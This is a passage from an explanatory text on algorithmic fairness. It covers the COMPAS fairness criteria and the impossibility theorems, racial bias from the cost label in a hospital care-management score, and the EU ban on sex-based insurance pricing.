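In Broward County the score flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, far from the equal rates the criterion requires. The criterion rests on the moral claim that a burden such as detention should fall on every group at the same rate, even if the groups' outcomes differ. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could meet it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

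They proposed equalized odds instead:

Equalized odds requires a score to flag Black and white defendants as high risk at the same rate among those who reoffend, and at the same rate among those who do not.

This equalises false positive rates when y = 0 and false negative rates when y = 1. The rationale is that people who go on to behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake. Black defendants who stay out of trouble, for example, should not be more likely to be flagged than white defendants who do the same. Hardt and his co-authors add that a decision-maker who has to accept the error rate of the group it predicts worst has a reason to collect better data on that group.

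Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates could affect sentencing by imagining a rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average racial difference in sentence is then the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the sentences are a year apart, then at the Broward rates Black defendants in this group would get an extra 2.6 months on average. Among those who would reoffend, Black defendants would get an extra 2.4 months on average because of the difference in false negative rates.

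Calibration looks at the same data from the other direction, starting from the score:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = Black) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = white), for every score s.

A stricter version, for scores that are probabilities, also requires both sides to equal s. The moral claim is that a given score should be the same evidence about a defendant of either race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a judge has an incentive to treat defendants with the same score differently because of race. COMPAS came close to meeting this criterion. Among defendants with a score of 7, police rearrested 61% of the Black defendants and 60% of the white ones, according to Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*.

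Northpointe's own criterion, predictive parity, is coarser than calibration. It requires the false discovery rate among everyone above the cutoff to be equal across groups. A calibrated score can fail it, because one group's flagged members may have mostly 9s and 10s while the other's have mostly 5s and 6s.

### An identity that links the error rates

Chouldechova showed that the gap ProPublica found follows from the property that Northpointe defended. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people flagged correctly, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. Wrong flags divided by correct flags must then equal (1 − PPV)/PPV:

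[FPR × (1 − p)] / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The Broward figures fit as follows.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The formula holds for any such table, so the match is no evidence for or against COMPAS. But the formula can be used to break down the gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three factors. The higher base rate among Black defendants multiplies their false positive rate by 1.63, the slightly more reliable flags multiply it by 0.85, and the lower false negative rate multiplies it by 1.38.

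Suppose Northpointe had matched the predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants to those for white defendants. The false positive rate would still be 38% for Black defendants, against 23% for white defendants. Lowering the Black rate to 23% while keeping the predictive values equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to 68%, meaning the score would miss that share of those who went on to a new arrest.

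### The theorem and how much room it leaves

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a related result about the scores themselves, which applies before anyone picks a cutoff. A score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every case perfectly. The first condition is the stricter form of calibration. The second is that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people with the outcome do too. These last two conditions extend equalized odds from flags to scores.

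A few lines of algebra are enough to see why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Call the average score of people without the outcome x and that of people with it y. The second and third conditions make x and y the same for both groups. In each group, therefore,

p = (1 − p)x + py, which is the same as p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

If x is above zero, then p/(1 − p) equals x/(1 − y). That number is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If x is zero, y must be 1, so everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1.

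Neither exception helps a court much. Nobody can predict rearrest perfectly, and when base rates are equal, the easiest way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score. The result also applies to human judgment, since the proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced. The same conflict later arose over a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, required only that a weighted sum of the two error rates match across groups, and found that even this looser condition often conflicts with calibration.

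How much a court must give up in practice depends on the data. If Black defendants in Broward County had the same error rates as white defendants, and base rates stayed as they are, the identity implies that 70% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants would have a new arrest. Equalized odds would thus produce a gap of 11 percentage points in predictive value, whereas the actual score had gaps of 21 and 20 points in the two error rates. Chouldechova thinks such a trade may sometimes be the best option. A court could make it by using a higher cutoff for Black defendants. She found that allowing even a small difference in predictive values makes a wide range of error rates possible.

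*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a criterion weaker than calibration, called Spanning, that avoids the conflict. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it is compatible with equalized odds even outside trivial cases. But it would not be enough for a judge who wants equal scores to mean equal risk.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that any of these properties deserves so much attention. He argues that an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that we have to study the organisation that uses it. Some evidence on pretrial scores supports him. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors cite a Virginia study that assigned supervision guidelines based on a risk tool to randomly chosen pretrial agencies. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely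 to be released before trial, and those released posed less risk on average than those released by the other agencies. Error rates alone would not have shown that effect. However, the sentencing example shows that error rates matter a great deal when a penalty depends directly on the flag.

### One risk threshold for everyone

A court that cannot satisfy every fairness criterion needs a reason to prefer one. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors start from the decision's purpose. Let r be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. Detaining the defendant then has an average net benefit of r − c. The best policy is therefore to detain everyone whose risk is above c and release everyone else, whatever their race. This policy prevents the most violent crime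 for a given number of detentions and applies the same standard to every defendant.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" proves that a court that also wants equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across races does best with a separate threshold for each race. The court will then detain some people whose risk is below c, the single threshold it would otherwise use, and release others whose risk is above it. To estimate the harm, the paper fits its own model of violent rearrest to 3,377 Broward County defendants, without using race, and assumes that the court detains 30% of them.

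| Requirement | Detainees who would be released under a single threshold | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

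As with the job aptitude test, such gaps can arise without any statistical bias. Suppose a county has two kinds of defendant, one with a true risk of 10% and the other with a true risk of 40%. The county estimates every risk correctly and detains anyone above 25%. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, but the two kinds are mixed in different proportions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 40% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
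| People at 10% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 25% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 60% |

The county treats everyone at the same risk identically, yet its pattern resembles the one in Broward County. A group's false positive rate depends on how many of its members lie above the threshold and how far above it, so the rate reflects the group's risk distribution as well as the court's standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the rate averages over people far from the margin where the decision is made.

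*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that a group's false positive rate can fall without any of its members being better off. Suppose the police begin arresting members of group A for minor drug offences and bring in 500 more people at 10% risk, all of whom the court releases. The group's false positive rate drops from 40% to 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel could also equalise false positive rates in the Broward data by making the Black defendants' scores less informative, until those scores ranked people barely better than chance.

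They also calculate that if the best single threshold in Broward County were 25%, equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% and 17%. The paper assigns the 31% to white defendants, but this must be a slip, since lowering the Black false positive rate requires a higher threshold for Black defendants and the paper later calls the white threshold too strict. With the thresholds corrected, white defendants at 20% risk would go to jail while Black defendants at 30% risk would be released. If most violence takes place within communities, Black residents would bear much of the added crime.

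This case for a single threshold depends on assumptions that a critic can reject. It assumes that detention does equal harm whoever is detained, but Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm, which could justify a different threshold. It also requires good estimates of risk, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose that 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and that a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. An official who wants to free every white defendant uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants.

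Good estimates may also require using a protected attribute. Among people in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A single cutoff would hold women to a stricter standard than men, and the remedy is to use sex in the model. Wisconsin does this, and its Supreme Court has upheld the practice. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

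### Hedden's coins and the replies

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the competing criteria are not requirements of fairness. He asks readers to imagine that everyone receives a coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room each person is in.

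Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |
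| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden tests eleven statistical criteria on this case, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness. He allows that a violation may be evidence that something is wrong, and he does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) had earlier argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

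The argument is about predictions, which Hedden separates from what people do with them. An unjust result may come from social conditions or from how a court acts on the score. He therefore accepts that the right response might be to use different risk thresholds for different groups, which the single-threshold argument was meant to rule out.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that one can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, whereas a court can't run repeated trials on a defendant and has to rely on the records of similar people. They consider this morally different because it may infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual, and equalized odds might be needed to compensate. This shows at most that equalized odds could be a requirement for such predictions. A second version of Hedden's case also weakens the reply. It uses any real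 behaviour, such as reoffending, and any perfectly calibrated algorithm, and again assigns people to the rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between rooms, and it is hard to see how the algorithm wrongs anyone because of the room they are in.

The analogy is weaker in its use of random rooms, because race affects where people live, how the police treat them and what their records contain, while a randomly assigned room affects none of these. Hedden acknowledges this but replies that a single fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether unequal error rates are unfair when the groups have a history of oppression.

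Other replies challenge calibration, the criterion he does not reject. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is unfair in some settings and acceptable in others, so no example settles whether fairness requires it in general. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with ordinary hiring, where people do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and concludes that one should be open to correcting unequal false positive rates after the fact.

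Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the moral claim made by defenders of calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for members of different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them. In the Broward data, 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 had a new arrest, but fewer than half of women with that score did. A judge cannot tell from calibration by race which figure applies to a Black woman with a score of 7. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu argues that it affects every attempt to derive fairness to an individual from the statistics of a group. The objection does not weaken Hedden's case against the other ten criteria, but it removes much of the reason for treating calibration as special.

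### Arrest as a label for crime

All the Broward figures depend on arrests. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the target as a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years, but both the company and ProPublica used an arrest as the label. Many offences never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" rows probably did reoffend. A comparison between groups may still be roughly right if police catch the same share of offenders in each, but if they catch a larger share of Black offenders, the label overstates the difference between the groups.

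There is good reason to suspect this for drug crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that minorities who commit drug offences are much more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offences. The disparity also distorts the inputs, because a Black defendant is likely to have more past drug arrests than a white defendant who sold the same amount, and so looks riskier. A model that includes race can learn to give these arrests less weight for Black defendants, but only if the labels it learns from are accurate.

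The fairness criteria cannot show whether arrests match crimes. Hardt and his co-authors call such criteria oblivious, meaning that they depend only on how often each combination of prediction, recorded outcome and group membership occurs. Two counties with the same frequencies therefore get the same results, even if arrests match crimes in only one of them.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 60% of each group in Broward County actually reoffended (an invented figure) and that policing alone caused the difference in new arrests. Police must then have arrested 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. Suppose also that, within each group, a reoffender's chance of arrest did not depend on the score.

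| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 45% | 23% |
| False positive rate, counting crimes | 39% | 9% |
| False discovery rate, counting arrests | 37% | 41% |
| False discovery rate, counting crimes | 27% | 10% |

On these assumptions, Northpointe's defence fails, because flags that looked equally reliable when checked against arrests would be wrong almost three times as often for Black defendants. The defence would hold if arrests reflected crime equally well in both groups, but the county's arrest table would be the same in either case.

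Only evidence from outside the arrest records can decide between the two possibilities, and some exists for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matched both victims' descriptions of offenders and people's own reports of offending. Another study found that white offenders were somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. The single-threshold calculation used that label and still produced false positive rates of 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. Anyone who attributes the whole gap to biased policing has to dispute this evidence. But the evidence does not extend to the general score that ProPublica examined, which also counts drug arrests.

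## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals across the United States use commercial risk scores to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, researchers found that one widely used score ranked Black patients the same as white patients who were less ill, because its developer had built it to predict medical costs. The researchers could compare each patient's score with bills, diagnoses and blood tests, whereas nobody in Broward County could check arrests against the crimes people had committed.

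### The programme and its score

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between how a patient would do with and without the programme, and hospitals can observe only one of those outcomes for each patient. They therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most, and they buy software to predict need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

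In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All the patients had health insurance.

The software's inputs were a year of each patient's insurance claims, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year from the claims, using cost as the label to stand in for the target, need for care. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

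### Sicker patients at the same score

The researchers compared Black and white patients with equal scores by counting their active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher on average, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues associate the blood pressure gap with a 7.6% difference in the overall death rate, and the HbA1c gap with a 30% difference.

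The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap in health between Black and white patients. They swapped a white patient above the cutoff for a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

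The 46.5% figure measures the size of the bias and is not a forecast of what a better model would select. The simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, data that would not be available in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black patients, so a very sick white patient below the cutoff could never gain a place.

### Accurate about cost, biased about need

The score was close to calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the score against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found it slightly too low for Black patients, if anything, and would probably have passed it.

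The score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

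In a hypothetical example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,500 on a Black patient. A predicted cost of $6,000 then corresponds to three conditions in a white patient and four in a Black patient. The prediction is correct for both, so neither more data nor a better method of fitting the model would remove the gap in health.

Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more, and their average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. Someone looking only at the average scores and costs could have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

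Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons for the lower spending. Even with insurance, poorer patients face obstacles such as transport, child care and time off work. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. How much each cause contributed cannot be determined from the hospital's data, but all of them lower the costs that the algorithm was trained to predict.

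Leaving out race could not correct this, because the software was trained on labels that understated Black patients' needs and could reproduce the difference from other inputs, such as past costs.

### Retraining on other labels

Cost had some advantages as a label. Insurers record it for everyone, it rises with illness, and care programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. However, evidence suggests that care programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

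The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, using the same method and leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third of the data.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
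|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Having the algorithm predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group it selected. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending but almost as much of its avoidable spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost very little by making the change.

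### The developer and the regulators

Obermeyer and colleagues sent their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay, aiming to put an improved label into a future version. They also offered other organisations free help with removing bias from health care algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a page from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

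Optum, the part of UnitedHealth Group that developed the algorithm, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a *Nature* news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. Optum argued that the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The hospital's enrolment records give this defence little support. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the records do not capture, but those choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

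On 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the study, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it (Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*). They followed the logic of disparate impact, calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not" (Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). But a company can show that a product is not discriminatory only relative to some measure, and Impact Pro would have done well if the measure were cost.

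The financial regulator returned to the subject in July 2024 with a memo on how insurers use external data and AI in underwriting and pricing, but not in care programmes. Insurers must test whether a system discriminates unfairly between "similarly situated individuals", and look for a less biased alternative if it affects one group disproportionately (Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*). The hospital study shows why it matters how "similarly situated" is defined, since two patients with the same expected costs may be in very different health.

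### The quality of interest and its record

Nobody can observe a patient's need for care directly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes between a "construct space", which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as need, and an "observed space", which contains what someone has recorded, such as bills, diagnoses and test results. An engineer has only the records, so any claim that her model treats people fairly rests on an assumption about how the records relate to the underlying quality.

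One such assumption is "what you see is what you get", under which the records preserve the real differences between people. For any two patients p and q,

|d(p, q) − d′(p, q)| ≤ ε,

where d is how far apart their needs are, d′ is how far apart their records are, and ε is a small number. If this holds, a model that gives similar scores to patients with similar records also gives similar scores to patients with similar needs.

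The opposing assumption, "we're all equal", holds that every group has nearly the same distribution of the underlying quality, so a large gap between groups in the records must come from how people made the records. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a model that produces nearly the same distribution of decisions for each group does not discriminate. If the assumption is false, the same model discriminates against the group with the stronger claim.

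*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) reduces the contrast to two assumptions about a person's true outcome Y′, recorded outcome Y and group Z. The first is that Y′ = Y, and the second is that Y′ is statistically independent of Z.

If a data set contains a gap between two groups, someone who makes the first assumption will keep the gap as legitimate signal, and someone who makes the second will remove it as bias. The data cannot show who is right. In a 2020 *Nature* comment (reprinted in the course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, edited by Stoyanovich and Wood), Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain that many different causal processes can produce identical data, so choosing between them takes experiments or outside knowledge.

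Neither assumption fits the hospital case. Treating cost as an accurate record of need hides part of Black patients' illness. But assuming the two groups were equally ill would have been worse for Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample, so demographic parity would have given them 11.9% of the places, while the biased score gave them 17.7%. Friedler and colleagues recognise that records can be skewed even when the groups truly differ.

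"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. A college might treat groups as equally able because it attributes any difference in achievement to circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as poor schools. This reasoning doesn't apply to a care programme, since a patient with diabetes needs treatment whatever caused the disease.

The hospital researchers assumed instead that diagnoses and test results reflect need more closely than bills do. This assumption is far more plausible than either alternative, but insurance claims alone cannot confirm it.

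### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A chronic condition appears in a patient's records only after the patient sees someone who diagnoses it. At the hospital, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. A model that predicts diagnosed conditions may therefore have the same bias as the cost model, but to a lesser degree.

To extend the invented example, suppose doctors diagnose 90% of white patients' chronic conditions and 80% of Black patients'. Among patients for whom the new model correctly predicts an average of 3.6 diagnosed conditions, white patients actually have an average of 4 conditions, diagnosed or not, and Black patients have 4.5.

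| Label | True conditions, white patients | True conditions, Black patients | Excess among Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, at a score of $6,000 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Diagnosed conditions, at a score of 3.6 | 4 | 4.5 | 12.5% |

The new label removes more than half of the gap, but an audit against diagnoses would show no gap left. The developer's 84% reduction has the same limitation, because the company measured it using recorded conditions.

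In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues found this kind of bias in diabetes data from a US health survey. Their sample contained about 18,000 adults surveyed from 2011 to 2018, who reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also took a blood test. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk for every group when the researchers checked it against diagnoses and blood tests combined. It underestimated risk most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to doctors is part of the reason.

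A defender of the hospital study can reply that, besides diagnoses, it used measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia, which do not come from bills. On all of these, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If several measures with different sources of error agree, a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, as is likely, the records make those patients look healthier than they are. Yet even in the records they were sicker than white patients with the same scores, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. The finding that the cost score was biased is therefore much more secure than any claim that a particular new label is unbiased.

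This reply is weaker if all the measures share a source of error. A hospital usually has laboratory results only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests, so poor access to care can affect both diagnoses and test results. The diabetes survey avoided much of this problem by testing people whether or not they had sought care. A hospital could similarly examine a random sample of its patients. It would still have to decide how to weigh, for example, kidney disease against depression, because no single measurement captures a person's need for care.

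### Keeping the cost label but leaving out past costs

Milliman, a consulting firm that sells competing risk scores, tested two of its own models. Both predict cost without using past costs as an input, and they make limited use of procedure codes. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) compared 135,247 Black Medicare patients with an equal number of white patients of similar ages. Among the 3% with the highest scores on one model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 coded chronic conditions and white patients had 21.7. The other model also showed almost no gap.

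Rode and Leida believe that leaving out past costs helped. Even setting aside the firm's interest in the result, the test is weak evidence for this because the Medicare data don't show the spending gap that caused the bias at the hospital. In the Medicare data, Black patients cost about 7% more than white patients of similar ages and had almost the same number of coded conditions. They may have received as much care as white patients for the same illnesses, or doctors may have left more of their illnesses unrecorded. The report includes the caveat that it cannot detect undiagnosed conditions.

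In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) compared two models trained to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. They used artificial patient records that the hospital researchers had released to protect privacy. These records imitate the statistical patterns of the originals. They counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients.

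Extra information usually improves a prediction, but here it improved the prediction of the wrong thing. Let Y be true need, Y′ recorded cost, Z an input such as past cost, and X all the other inputs. If the prediction changes in a straight line with Z, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving Z out will not make the prediction of need worse, and will generally improve it, when

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

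Cov(Y, Z | X) is positive if need tends to rise with Z among people whose other inputs are the same, and negative if it tends to fall. If two patients have the same diagnoses but one spent much less last year, that patient is likely to spend less in the future too. But a patient who received the same diagnoses in fewer visits may have more undiscovered illness, and so need more care. In that case, using past cost improves the prediction of future spending but worsens the prediction of need.

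A hospital can calculate the sign for cost from its own records, but the sign for need depends on a quantity it does not have. The decision to drop an input therefore rests again on an assumption about how cost and need are related. If cost differed from need only by random error unrelated to the inputs, leaving out past costs would generally make the predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small group of people where possible. Even a group too small to train a model could help a hospital decide which inputs to keep.

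## Insurance prices without sex: how other inputs take over

Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to price new policies without regard to the customer's sex. Sex helps car insurers predict cost. Cost is their actual target, whereas the hospital algorithm went wrong because it used cost as a poor label for illness. The EU excluded sex because it failed the second condition for legitimate signal, acceptable use. An insurer can comply by deleting sex from its pricing formula, but the formula then gives more weight to occupation, type of car and other inputs that differ between men and women, so part of the old price gap returns.

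### The Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women equally, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state allowed pricing by sex in life insurance, though Belgium did not allow it in car insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two men challenged the Belgian exception. *Injustice by Generalization*, a commentary on the case, reports that insurers had charged the two men more for life insurance than women of the same age and health.

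The Belgian Constitutional Court referred the question to the EU's highest court, which answered it in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). The directive was based on the premise that men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance. The EU court therefore reasoned that an exception with no end date worked against the directive's purpose of equal treatment, and declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012. It did this even though sex is useful for predicting claims, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out.

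Insurers may still charge by age. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that two people of different ages are not in a comparable situation for life insurance. Age and sex both predict claims, but the law treats them differently because of a judgment about which people are comparable.

Under the guidelines, insurers may also keep recording customers' sex. They can use it to calculate reserves, price reinsurance and aim advertising at men or women, as long as it does not change what an individual pays. They may price by inputs that correlate with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission accepts engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars on average, but rejects the size or weight of the driver. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, similarly considered shoe size an unlawful stand-in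 for sex, and warned that higher premiums for builders, who are more often men, could amount to indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

### British premiums before and after the ban

Price-comparison sites tracked car insurance premiums in Britain, then an EU member. In March 2011 the average comprehensive premium was £728 for men and £655 for women, according to figures published by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011). Among drivers aged 17 to 20, the averages were £2,976 for men and £1,694 for women.

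A month after the ban took effect, Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling and young women pay* (2013) reported that premiums had risen 8% for women and fallen 6% for men, which cut the gap from 14% to 2%. Women aged 17 and 18 were paying 50% more. But another site, comparethemarket.com, reported average premiums of £592 for men and £494 for women in January 2013, a gap of 20%. The sites presumably drew on different customers, and their figures don't show how far the overall gap closed.

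Men have continued to pay more than women. Auto Express' *Men pay £101 more for car insurance than women* gives later averages of £812 for men and £711 for women, and describes the gap as growing. The gap had been £81 a year earlier, so it grew only from 13% to 14% of the women's average. Most of the increase in pounds came from a general rise in premiums. Reynard's (2019) *Car insurance still pricier for men in spite of EU rules* reports that men could pay up to £180 more in 2019.

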